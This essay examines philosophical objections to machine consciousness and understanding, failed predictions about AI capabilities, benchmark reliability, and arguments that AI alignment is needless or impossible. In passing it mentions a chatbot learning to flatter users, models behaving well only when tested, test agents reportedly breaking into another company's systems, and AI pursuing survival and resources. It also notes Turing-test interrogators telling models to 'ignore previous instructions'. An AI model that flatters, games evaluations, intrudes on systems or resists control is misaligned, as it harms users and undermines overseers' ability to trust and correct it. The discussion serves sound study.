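Campero and colleagues sort 14 objections to consciousness in digital machines, without taking sides. They first ask which level of a system an objection is about:

- Inputs and outputs: what the system can do, such as putting a list in order.
- Algorithm: the method it uses. There are several ways to sort a list, and all of them give the same result.
- Physical structure: what carries out the method, and how its parts are connected.

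They also grade each objection by how much it would rule out if correct. A Degree 1 objection would mean that computation alone doesn't make something conscious, though a digital machine might still be conscious. A Degree 2 objection would mean that digital consciousness is unlikely in practice, and a Degree 3 objection would mean that it is impossible.

| Objection | Level | Degree |
|---|---|---|
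| Consciousness involves an ability no program has (Lucas, Penrose) | Inputs and outputs | 3 |
| Consciousness depends on the brain's biological complexity (Seth, Cao) | Physical structure | 2 |
| Consciousness depends on causal structure (integrated information theory) | Physical structure | 3 |

Campero and colleagues leave the Chinese room argument out of their scheme because some people read it as aimed only at programs that follow explicit rules, like Schank's, while others read it as aimed at every program, including neural networks. Searle clearly meant it to apply to every program.

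The levels help us judge what an objection implies about capability. Someone who objects at the level of inputs and outputs must think there is something a digital machine can't do, so a machine that did it would prove her wrong. Someone who objects to the machine's physical structure need not predict any failure.

### What Searle allows a machine to do

The Chinese room argument works only if the man's answers are perfect. If they were bad, nobody would be surprised that he didn't understand Chinese. Searle says that a system can have human capacities in some area with no understanding, and gives his desk adding machine as an example.

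Searle's Chinese room argument, if it succeeds, limits what a machine can mean or experience but not what it can do, so it gives no reason to expect machines to remain less capable than people. If a doctor in Beijing passed a patient's test results into the room and got back the correct diagnosis, the patient would recover just as quickly as if the man inside had understood the diagnosis.

Seth makes a similar distinction. He says intelligence is broadly about what a system does, so an accurate enough simulation of it may count as the real thing. He adds that some forms of intelligence might depend on living material in ways no computer could simulate well enough. That would limit what computers can do, but he presents it only as a possibility.

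### Does understanding show in performance?

Many people who work on AI think Searle is wrong to separate understanding from the ability to demonstrate it. A teacher checks whether a pupil understands fractions by giving him a new problem, asking him to explain his answer and perhaps showing him a wrong answer to correct. If a machine passed every test of this kind, it would be hard to say what the machine still lacked.

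Searle agrees that we would naturally credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a person. But he thinks we would stop doing so on learning that a man inside it was matching meaningless symbols, because the behaviour would then have another explanation. A complete account of a woman's nerve cells would also explain her behaviour without mentioning understanding, though, and nobody would conclude that she understands nothing. Searle would say that her nerve cells produce understanding and the symbols don't, but this assumes the special powers of the brain that the Chinese room argument was supposed to help establish.

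Part of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. If it means the ability to use information correctly in a wide range of situations, a machine can have it, and we can test for it. The best tests use situations unlike those the machine has seen. For example, in a new version of Schank's restaurant story, the man might leave without paying because the kitchen is on fire and return the next day to pay. A program that knew only the usual pattern of a restaurant visit might wrongly say that he was angry about the food.

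Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. In 2022 Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without any description of the board. The model's internal activity kept track of which pieces were where. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a different position, the model chose moves that fitted the new position. This is evidence that the model had learned something about the game and not just which symbol tends to follow which. Searle would say that the model's representation of the board is only more symbols.

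If understanding requires experience, evidence that a machine understands is much harder to get. A chatbot's claim to be conscious is weak evidence, because it learned to talk from people who often describe their experiences. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have suggested testing a system that has never encountered such descriptions, to see whether it comes up with ideas such as a mind leaving its body. A system that did so would be surprising, but Seth could still object that it was not alive, and Tononi would still need to know its Φ before calling it conscious.

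Even replacing neurons in a real patient would not settle the matter. Chalmers admits he knows in advance that the patient would report that nothing had changed. If the chips worked, the patient would have to say this whether or not it was true. If the patient began to behave differently, that would support Cao's view that silicon can't do what neurons do.

Scientists can compare what happens in people's brains when they consciously see a picture and when it flashes by too quickly for them to notice. They could then check whether a machine has whatever makes the difference. But everyone they can test this way has both a brain's organisation and its living tissue, so the experiments can't easily show whether consciousness requires the organisation or the tissue.

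## Tasks that machines were said never to master

There is no agreed test for whether a machine has experiences. A claim that no machine will ever do a particular task is easier to check, because a single machine that does the task refutes it. People have made such claims about originality, translation, chess and conversation, among other things, and some are now old enough to judge.

### Can a machine originate anything?

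Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything". She was describing one machine, which Babbage never finished, but later writers turned her remark into a general argument:

1. A machine does only what people know how to order it to do.
2. Nothing that people already know how to order is original.
3. So no machine can originate anything.

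Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had rushed to work out what they would do and made a mistake. He thought his critics were assuming that anyone who knows some facts immediately sees everything that follows from them. But the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, and nobody has yet worked out the answer.

Premise 1 is false of systems that learn. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that several commentators thought was a mistake. The move turned out to be strong, and professional players studied it afterwards. AlphaGo's developers could not have told it to play there, because none of them played Go nearly that well. A defender of the argument can reply that the developers ordered the training that led to the move, but a music teacher who makes a pupil practise has not written the pupil's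 songs. Turing asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not grown from something they were taught.

A more recent example appears in Sammons's sceptical paper *No, Artificial General Intelligence is Not Coming* (2026), which mentions that an AI system disproved the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns when a set of polynomial formulas can be run backwards, and mathematicians had failed to settle it for most of a century. Anyone can check a counterexample by calculation.

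The argument is still right that people chose the goals, but this is less reassuring than the original claim, which suggested that machines would do only what they were ordered to do. AlphaGo's developers chose the goal of winning and left the program to find the moves. Similarly, a chatbot can learn to flatter its users as a way to reach the goal its developers chose.

### Turing's list of disabilities

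Turing listed other things that people said no machine would ever do, including having a sense of humour, making mistakes, making someone fall in love with it, thinking about itself and behaving in as many different ways as a person. He noticed that people seldom gave reasons, and suspected that they were generalising from the machines they knew, which were ugly, built for one job and useless for a slightly different one. He compared these people to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

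Some of the supposed limits were limits of storage. Turing said that criticizing a machine for its lack of varied behavior was just a way of saying that it had little memory. Shortly before 1950, storage for even a thousand digits was unusual, while a cheap phone now stores hundreds of billions.

The claim that machines can't make mistakes depends on confusing two kinds of error. A machine that works exactly as designed makes no errors of functioning, but it can still print a false sentence, which Turing called an error of conclusion. He expected any machine that learned from experience to make such errors sometimes, as chatbots do when they invent references.

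Machines now do other things on the list too, at least as far as behaviour goes. Programmers use AI systems to revise the code of AI systems, which is close to what Turing had in mind when he said a machine could be its own subject matter. Some people say they have fallen in love with their companion chatbots. It is harder to say whether a chatbot can be kind, because people disagree about whether kindness requires feeling anything.

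### Dreyfus on skill and rules

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did give reasons in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation that began by comparing AI researchers' forecasts with their results. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Three years later, a ten-year-old beginner beat the chess program Simon had helped to write. A leading researcher praised another program for finding a geometry proof that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found that Pappus had published it in about AD 300.

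He saw early success followed by unexpected trouble in each branch of the field. In translation, a computerised dictionary was easy to build, but American government agencies then spent about $16 million in ten years without getting good translations. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave an example in 1960. A boy is looking for his toy box and finds it in the pen. A reader knows the pen must be a playpen, because a toy box will not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed no imaginable program would work this out.

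Dreyfus thought that people rely on three abilities that programs lacked:

- Fringe consciousness, or being aware of things without attending to them. A chess player may sense that one side of the board needs care before she has considered any moves there.
- Telling what is essential to a problem from what is incidental.
- Tolerating ambiguity, as the reader does with "pen".

In later books he traced these abilities to a background of bodily skills, needs and customs. His argument is roughly this:

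1. Skilled people act on a sense of what matters in a situation.
2. This sense depends on a background that nobody can write down as rules, because every rule needs further rules about when it applies.
3. A digital computer can use only what someone has written down as facts and rules.
4. So no digital computer can match human skill.

An experienced driver who sees a ball roll into the road brakes because a child may follow. A programmer could write a rule to brake for balls, but it would need exceptions for a ball on the far side of a fence or for a lorry close behind, and those exceptions would need exceptions too.

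### Where Dreyfus was right

Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his time, which worked from explicit facts and rules. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began a project called Cyc to write down common sense by hand. After several decades his team had entered millions of statements, but Cyc still could not hold an ordinary conversation. The expert systems that companies bought in the 1980s followed rules taken from interviews with specialists, and they often failed on cases their programmers had not foreseen.

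Turing had already accepted something like premise 2. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, such as a faulty traffic light that shows red and green together. But he distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour, which describe what a body does whether or not its owner knows them. A driver may follow no rule about balls while her nerve cells follow the laws of physics exactly. Turing added that failing to find such laws does not show that there are none. He had written a short program that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones.

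In a long and angry reply, Seymour Papert of MIT made the related criticism that Dreyfus treated being unable to imagine how an algorithm would work as a reason to believe that none could work. Daily Papert reproduces this criticism in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*.

Premise 3 does not apply to learned systems. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, later described two schools of AI research. One used logic to manipulate symbols and took problem-solving as its model of intelligence. The other used statistics, simulated networks of neurons and took learning as its model. Today's language models come from the second school. They run on digital computers and follow exact rules of arithmetic, but nobody has written them a rule about pens or balls. If you ask a current chatbot about Bar-Hillel's toy box, it will normally say that the pen is a playpen.

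In 1965 Dreyfus distinguished four kinds of intelligent activity and wrote that two of them must await "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only prototype. Taken literally, he was wrong, because neural networks run on ordinary computers. But they are loosely modelled on the brain, and by 1992 he agreed that they could capture some of what he had found missing.

The part of his argument about the body is harder to judge. A language model has learned about balls and children only from what people have written and photographed. That is enough to answer questions about them, but catching a ball is a different skill. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) describes Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is easy for computers and walking is hard, while the reverse is true for people.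 It also mentions a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen.

Driving is the best evidence that a machine can learn a physical skill. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote that it was hard to imagine finding the rules by which a driver turns left across oncoming traffic. Waymo's driverless taxis, which have carried the public since 2020, make this turn every day. Engineers trained much of the software on examples instead of finding a complete set of rules. But the taxis work only in areas that the company has mapped, and staff can advise a car that gets stuck.

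### Conversation

Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the computer from the person after five minutes. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested this in 1,023 games with 284 people, some of them students and the rest recruited online. In each game the interrogator held both conversations side by side on a split screen and gave a verdict after five minutes.

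The researchers told some of the models to act as a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 per cent of its games when it had these instructions, and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56 per cent. When the researchers told the models only to convince the interrogator that they were human, the rates were 36 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 38 per cent for Llama. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 15-minute games, and GPT-5 passed as human in 59 per cent of them, according to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

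Turing forecast that a machine would fool the interrogator in 30 per cent of games. Both models reached that rate even without a persona, though about a quarter of a century later than he predicted. But ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that turns people's remarks back into questions, came close with 23 per cent, so the test is not a demanding test of intelligence.

Interrogators also made the test easier for the machine than they had to. In 61 per cent of games they made small talk, and in only 12 per cent did they test knowledge or reasoning. They did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. One interrogator took a witness to be human because it had made an error, though Turing had expected a machine to add wrong answers on purpose. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen as saying that the test increasingly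 measures "humanlikeness" and not brainpower.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a similar experiment in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to reveal the machine. In 36 games the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The sample is small, but there is no sign that the judges could tell the difference.

Speech is harder for machines. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that, in English tests, listeners judged the most convincing of 11 systems to be human 37.8 per cent of the time, compared with 86.7 per cent for human speakers. Most of the systems were from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

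### Chess and unfamiliar puzzles

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", which was true then, though people often say he claimed that no computer would ever play good chess. Two years later he lost a game to a program called Mac Hack. He protested that he had never ruled out chess-playing computers, although Papert had read him as explaining why they were impossible.

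Deep Blue's victory in 1997 showed that a machine could beat the world chess champion, but it changed few minds about intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues say that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is not objectively good at chess, because any strong program beats him. They think people are simply bad at the game. If they are right, we can infer little about how much intelligence a task requires from how hard people find it.

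A better test of general ability would use problems the machine has not practised, which the ARC Prize Foundation tries to provide. In its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. The best score the foundation reported rose from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to 92.5 per cent in July 2026.

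By then the foundation had released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games without instructions. Players must discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. The best AI score on the standard setup was 0.50 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that setup and 99.9 per cent on another, which used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model remembers. The foundation treats the 62.7 per cent score as the fair comparison with other models. The tools are like notes a person might take during a game, which would not be cheating, but the gap shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model.

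### How far to trust the scores

Landgrebe and Smith argue that rising benchmark scores are poor evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench, in which a model has to repair real faults in published software and automatic tests check the repairs. Companies had been reporting scores near 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that people had checked.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting these scores. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Those 82 make up 16 per cent of the whole collection, and nobody knows how many of the other problems are flawed. Some tests rejected working repairs, which makes models look worse than they are.

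The audit also found contamination, which inflates models' scores. Several companies' models could reproduce some of the official answers, presumably because those answers were in their training data. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, which includes companies' unpublished code, when it came out, while similar models scored over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith fairly point out that SWE-bench Pro's problems are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the difference. They also cite a review of 55 studies that found no reliable way to detect it.

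It therefore matters who has seen the problems. Anyone can read the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't publish the problems it uses for its verified scores, but it calls them semi-private because it has to send them to companies' computers to test the models. FrontierMath is mostly private, though OpenAI has seen many of its problems. A Turing test has no set questions to leak, since the interrogators make up their own. A company can still prepare its model for a private test by training it on thousands of similar puzzles.

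Other evidence suggests that models do worse at long and untidy jobs. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether AI systems can do office work on a computer, and the full-completion rate reported in June 2026 was 20.6 per cent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers, so the agents could not have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. The test covered only two papers, but it was closer to a researcher's job than answering exam questions is.

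Landgrebe and Smith admit that the audits "do not by themselves supply an empirical case against" the possibility of AGI, because a flawed benchmark shows only that one measuring instrument doesn't work. They also accept that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to resist contamination.

### Judging a claim of "never"

| Year | Claim | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
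| 1842 | The Analytical Engine originates nothing | Lovelace | Trained systems have found moves and results that nobody knew, but people set the goals |
| 1950 | By about 2000, interrogators will be right at most 70% of the time | Turing | Came true about 25 years late |
| 1957 | A computer will be chess champion within ten years | Simon | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1960 | No program could tell which kind of pen holds a toy box | Bar-Hillel | Chatbots can |
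| 1965 | Two kinds of intelligent activity need a different sort of computer | Dreyfus | Neural networks on digital computers do much of this, but physical skill lags behind |
| 2022 | No machine will ever be generally intelligent | Landgrebe and Smith | Undecided |

The table does not show that sceptics are usually wrong, because a claim that something will never happen can be disproved but never confirmed. A list of settled cases will therefore always contain more failures than successes. The optimists in the table predicted successes decades too early, and Dreyfus judged the AI of the 1960s better than its builders did.

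The failed predictions weaken the argument that machines will never do something because they have never done it. This is how Turing's English children reason, and such reasoning has failed often enough that it should carry little weight. An argument that gives a reason, such as Lucas's or Landgrebe and Smith's, must be answered by addressing that reason. Lucas's argument, for example, could not be refuted by a chess result or supported by a failed test.

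When a machine does what people said it couldn't, a sceptic can say that the task never needed real intelligence. This is sometimes correct, and most people now believe it about chess. But a sceptic who says this every time is no longer predicting anything. It would help if sceptics named in advance the next task they think machines can't do, as Bar-Hillel did.

Sammons instead argues that AI is good at only a "thin slice" of intelligence, and compares it to a man who dribbles a basketball brilliantly but can't shoot, pass or defend. No single success could refute this claim about range, but a long and varied list of successes would count against it. His own article already mentions two quite different examples, the Jacobian conjecture and a car he repaired with an AI system's advice.

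Landgrebe and Smith come closer to naming a test, predicting that machines will fail on problems that are kept hidden and continually renewed. The ARC-AGI puzzles partly fit this description, and machines' scores on them have risen. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that, unlike life, every puzzle follows a fixed format.

Current failures are also a poor basis for deciding that alignment is unnecessary. The best AI systems scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, but by September that was no longer true. We can't tell from a low score on OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 whether scores will rise in the same way or the test will prove much harder.

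## What a missing soul or conscience would mean for alignment

Some people argue that a machine without a soul, a conscience or any experiences could never threaten anyone, so nobody needs to align it. Others argue that nobody could align it, because nothing without a conscience can be good. Even if no machine will ever have any of these, both arguments need a further claim about what a soul or a conscience does, and they usually fail at that claim.

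### Would a soulless machine be harmless?

People who think that alignment is needless often reason as follows:

1. No machine has a soul.
2. Without a soul, nothing can act in ways that would make it a danger to its makers.
3. So machines will never be a danger to their makers, and aligning them is a waste of effort.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superhuman AI would probably lead to human extinction. The book's online material answers this kind of argument in *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?* It says that humans probably have no such feature, and that it hardly matters if they do, because the important question is whether machines become able to "predict and steer the world".

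A machine predicts by working out what each possible action would lead to, and steers by picking the action that leads to a particular outcome. Deep Blue did both within a game of chess, and whether it had a soul made no difference to Kasparov's defeat. Without wanting the money, a program can empty a company's bank account by predicting which employee will open a fraudulent email and wording the email to suit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that AI agents OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, that July.

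This reply works well against someone who, like Searle in his Chinese room argument, denies that machines understand but not that they can perform tasks. Someone who thinks planning itself requires a soul can accept the test and predict that machines will fail it outside a few narrow fields. That prediction is a claim about capability, so she has to defend it against the evidence of what machines do.

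Others grant that machines may be very capable but say the machines have no motive to harm anyone. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) write in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that evolution and a common history gave humans drives such as survival and competition. Because AI lacks that background, they think it is unlikely to intend to harm humanity, and they see misuse by people as the main risk.

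But a machine can do harm without a grudge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. Quanta Magazine describes his best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. Bostrom also argued that an intelligent machine would try to survive and gather resources, because both help with nearly any goal. The paper clip machine might therefore use up things people need without feeling anything about those people.

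Nobody knows whether real systems would become so single-minded. But people who believe that conscience comes from the soul should find the orthogonality thesis easy to accept, because they already think that a machine could be clever without being good. They also have more reason than most to want alignment research, since they can't hope that a machine will develop a conscience as it gets smarter.

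### Having values and acting on them

The opposite conclusion, that alignment is impossible, often depends on confusing having a value with acting in line with it. In 1785 Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else. He may do this because he values honesty or only because honesty is good for business, but the child pays a fair price either way. Alignment requires only that a machine act as the shopkeeper does, whichever motive he has.

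An AI without a conscience would still have to behave well reliably to count as aligned. A shopkeeper who cares only about his reputation might cheat a tourist who will never come back, and an AI model that behaves well only when it detects a test is not aligned. Conscience is supposed to keep people honest in such cases, so it is fair to ask what would do the same for a machine.

A surgeon who has never felt empathy might still take pride in her work. Pride makes her careful, as empathy does other people, and she goes through the safety checks even at three in the morning, when nobody would notice if she skipped one. Most patients would be better off with her than with a compassionate surgeon who drinks. A sceptic can object that she still has a soul, and perhaps an unusual sort of conscience, so her example does not prove that a machine could be equally dependable. But if good conduct can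 rest on more than one kind of motive, the sceptic needs a reason to think that every such motive requires a soul.

A situation nobody foresaw is a harder test. Suppose a family tells a care robot to keep the front door locked at night because the grandfather wanders. One night the kitchen catches fire. Anyone who loved him would open the door, but a robot that followed its instructions literally would keep it locked. The sceptic will say only someone who shares the family's values can see what the instruction was for.

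However, people can often work out what others value without sharing those values. A caterer who is not Jewish can run a kosher kitchen, and if a supplier offers him lab-grown meat, he can ask the supervising rabbi instead of guessing. The robot has no time to ask, so it has to predict what the family would say. Predicting that is a capability, and in a fire it is not a very demanding one. The robot must also act on its prediction. Whether training can make it do so every time is a serious question, but the answer does not obviously depend on whether it has a soul.

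Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who are aligned with ants, meaning they do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. In one of his stories, a disease spreads that the humans could have contained if they had spent some time learning about the world. A stronger conscience would not have helped them much, because they lacked knowledge that the ants could not have told them to look for.

### Does goodness require a human life?

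One argument that alignment is impossible starts from how people become good. The writer slashframe, in *AI Alignment is the 21st Century's Version of Perpetual Motion*, puts it roughly like this:

1. Good people are good because they have grown up through living human lives, and not because their brains run good software.
2. A set of silicon chips cannot live a human life.
3. So it cannot be a morally good person.
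4. So trying to make one that we can trust to act like a good person is trying to do the impossible.

The first premise is plausible as an account of people. A child learns what cruelty is partly by suffering it and by seeing a friend cry. But step 4 is about conduct, so even if the first three steps are right, it needs the extra claim that nothing else could produce the same conduct. The example of the surgeon is a reason to doubt that claim.

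Living a human life also does not guarantee goodness. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to Nazi death camps, had a childhood, a wife and four sons. His example makes it harder to argue that living a human life makes people trustworthy, though it does not prove that good conduct is possible without one.

Iashvili (2024), in *Beyond Competence*, makes the more moderate argument that today's AI systems have, in Daniel Dennett's phrase, competence without comprehension. His example is Google's chatbot Gemini. When someone asked whether it would be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, Gemini replied that misgendering was never acceptable. Iashvili would prefer an AI that hesitates like Hamlet to one as efficient as Eichmann. He thinks a machine that understood morality would be safer because it would have to argue with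 itself before doing something terrible.

Gemini failed to weigh one consideration against another, and better training might correct that without giving a model any experiences. Understanding probably makes a system safer in some ways, since the care robot needs to grasp why the family locks the door. But a fraudster who preys on widows understands loneliness very well. An AI system that understood people better would be better at both serving and manipulating them, so its makers would still have to make sure it served them. Iashvili accepts that even a machine with full comprehension might misbehave, and he concludes that people can manage alignment but can't solve it permanently.

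### Values that nobody can write down

Dreyfus's point that every rule needs further rules applies to good conduct as well as skill. If aligning a machine means giving it a complete set of moral rules, nobody can align one. Iashvili gives the example of a rule against helping people break into cars. The rule seems sensible, but it would also forbid helping you get into your own car when your dog is overheating inside.

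Developers now teach models mostly by example, which seems to avoid the problem. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) extends the argument to cover examples as well:

1. To teach a machine a rule by example, people must supply examples that mark the rule's boundaries in every context.
2. They can do that only if they already know what the rule requires in every context.
3. If they knew that, they could have written the rule down, and they can't.
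4. So machine learning can never produce perfectly safe AI.

The first premise is too strong, because learners can generalise. English speakers say "a big red bus" and never "a red big bus", and most of them learned this order from parents who could not have stated the rule. The parents only had to speak and occasionally correct a mistake. Similarly, people who train a chatbot can judge one answer at a time without a theory of what makes answers good. If the premise were true, chatbots could not have learned that a toy box will not fit inside a writing pen, since nobody supplied examples covering every kind of pen.

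A defender of the argument can say that children share a human nature with their parents and so are likely to generalise as their parents would, while machines may not. Language models learn from human writing, which should help, but nobody knows how much. The word "perfectly" in step 4 also matters, because no finite set of examples guarantees good behaviour in the next case, just as no finite set of sums showed whether Ross's calculator was adding. A model's good conduct during training fits both the rule "behave well" and the rule "behave well until release".

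Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* makes a similar argument from scale and calls alignment a fool's errand. Chess has only 64 squares, yet it has more possibilities than anyone could go through. An AI system that talks to the public faces far more situations than that, so its developers cannot test them all.

Developers certainly can't test an AI system in every situation, but a large number of untested situations does not by itself make a system unreliable. Chess programs play superbly in positions that nobody has ever seen. Chess is an easier case, though, because its rules determine who has won. Nothing comparable determines whether a chatbot gave a lonely teenager good advice, so its developers have less to train it with and check it against.

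### A moral sense that only God can give

Elizabeth Scalia, a Catholic columnist, argues in The Dialog, a Catholic newspaper, that an AI system "cannot be trusted in matters of justice or mercy" because it has no conscience and never will. She says that God understands human conscience because he understands the spirit he gave to people. In her view, human inventors barely understand themselves and cannot put this spirit into machinery.

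A critic could reply, as Turing did to the theological objection, that God could give a machine a moral sense if he chose to. Even if he never does, people could still make moral judgements and build machines that act in accord with them. Engineers who understand the value of life can set a limit on a hospital pump that stops it from delivering a fatal dose of morphine, even though the pump has no such understanding. But a pump has one simple job, and nobody can set a limit in advance for everything a chatbot might say.

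Scalia may well be right that a machine should never sentence a prisoner. That is a conclusion about which jobs to give machines, and people would have to make sure machines kept to those jobs. A believer who shares her view also has no reason to leave a machine unrestrained in the jobs it does have, such as running a power grid. If the machine has no conscience to restrain it, its makers have to restrain it some other way.

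### Anthropic's talks with religious scholars

Scalia was responding to a newspaper article about meetings between religious scholars and Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic Wants Claude to Be Moral. Is Religion Really the Answer?*, the company has publicly said it wants Claude to be truly good, wise and virtuous. In late March 2026, Anthropic invited about 15 Christian leaders to its headquarters for a two-day summit. Beliefnet (2026) reports that the guests came from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business, and that the staff wanted advice on Claude's moral and spiritual development.

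At one point the participants discussed whether a chatbot could be a "child of God", according to Business Report (2026), but whether Claude has experiences was not a central question. The visitors spent most of the discussions with researchers who study how Claude works internally. Those researchers had recently suggested that such systems may have "functional emotions", and one of their experiments found signs of "desperation" when they restricted an AI assistant. Some staff did not want to rule out that they were creating a creature to which they owed a moral duty, while others did not find that way of thinking useful. In Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, Brian Green, a technology ethicist who took part, said the company had realised its power was outstripping its "in-house wisdom".

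Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes later, wider talks with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company says it does not want to align Claude with any one tradition. At one meeting, scholars of character formation stressed how much people depend on a mentor who acts as an outside conscience. This led researchers to test a tool that Claude could use in the middle of a task to get a short reminder of its own ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before an important step. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, Claude misbehaved markedly less often on several of the company's tests.

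This is a small piece of evidence that a machine's conduct can improve even if no one has settled what is going on inside it. Anthropic has given no figures, and it does not yet know whether Claude did better because of the reminder itself or just because it paused. In remarks on Pope Leo's encyclical, Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, said that his team had found internal states in the models that work like joy, fear and grief, but added, "I don't know what that means".

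### Whose values?

A company that consults 15 traditions will find that they disagree. Magnus Vinding, in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, thinks such disagreement makes the whole project of alignment confused. He describes alignment as an attempt to copy human preferences into a machine's goals, and argues that there is no single set of preferences to copy. For example, some philosophers think the ideal number of people in the future is zero, while others think it is enormous. No machine's goal could satisfy both. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, similarly objects that alignment presumes a stable and identifiable set of human values.

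Vinding has a second argument, which applies even to one person:

1. A human brain holds far too little information to have preferences about every situation that might arise.
2. So in many future situations, a person's present preferences do not settle what she would want.
3. So no machine can work out the answer from her preferences, however well it knows them.

Vinding compares this to asking what our ancestors of ten million years ago would have wanted us to do about colonising space. We can only guess what someone would say after learning more, because a small amount of new information can reverse their view. His own view changed from one form of utilitarianism to another after he read some arguments that were new to him.

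The philosopher Loncar argues in *Artificial Superintelligence & Why the Alignment Problem Can't Be Solved* that human conduct makes alignment impossible, because people who are not aligned themselves cannot align AI. AI systems learn from what humans have said and done, and he thinks much of this is oppression and contradiction.

None of these arguments depends on a soul or any other uniquely human feature. Even if machines had souls, people would still disagree about the ideal population of the galaxy and would still have treated one another badly. The arguments are also weaker against modest goals than against grand ones. A taxi driver can serve one passenger going to a left-wing rally and another going to a right-wing one without settling their dispute. People who disagree about the galaxy's population nearly all agree that a machine running a power grid should not cut off a hospital.

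Vinding's second argument does apply to the care robot. If the grandfather's family had never thought about some strange new situation, there might be no fact about what they wanted, and the robot could not be blamed for missing it. But the same is true of a devoted human nurse, who would do what seemed reasonable and ask the family when she could. A machine could also follow people's preferences as they formed. Vinding accepts that people can build machines with rules and mechanisms that reflect a rough compromise among those people, and denies only that they can precisely control the future.

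One reply to Loncar is that flawed teachers sometimes produce better pupils, as when a smoker brings up a daughter who never smokes. The written record contains both defences of slavery and the arguments that defeated them, and developers can train a model to act on those arguments rather than the defences. But developers then have to choose which parts of the record a model should follow, and Loncar is right that the data doesn't determine that choice.

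### Pope Leo and C. S. Lewis on who decides

Pope Leo takes up this choice in *Magnifica Humanitas*, in a passage quoted by The Dialog. He writes that calling for AI to be aligned with human values is not enough. People must also be able to discuss openly which ethical frameworks developers use, and judge them by shared standards of social justice. Otherwise, whoever controls AI will build in a private view of morality, which will become the "invisible infrastructure" of these systems. He adds that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people decide its morality.

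Scalia quotes this in support of her view, but it fits badly with the claim that alignment is impossible. Worrying that a few people will give an AI system their moral outlook makes sense only if it can be given one. In this passage the pope seems more concerned that alignment might work and serve the wrong people than that it can't work.

The Christian writer C. S. Lewis expressed a similar fear in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He predicted that science would eventually give one generation the power to decide what all later generations would value. In practice, a small group he called the conditioners would decide. Man's conquest of nature would then mean "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men".

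Parents and teachers have always shaped children's values, but Lewis thought that they used to do it under a moral law that bound them too. He called this law the Tao and believed that cultures everywhere had recognised it. A Roman father who sincerely taught his son that it was noble to die for his country was passing on his own belief, as a grown bird teaches a young one to fly. The conditioners would believe in no such law. They would shape people as a poultry-keeper shapes chicks, for purposes the chicks know nothing about. Lewis concluded that without belief in objective values, all rule is tyranny.

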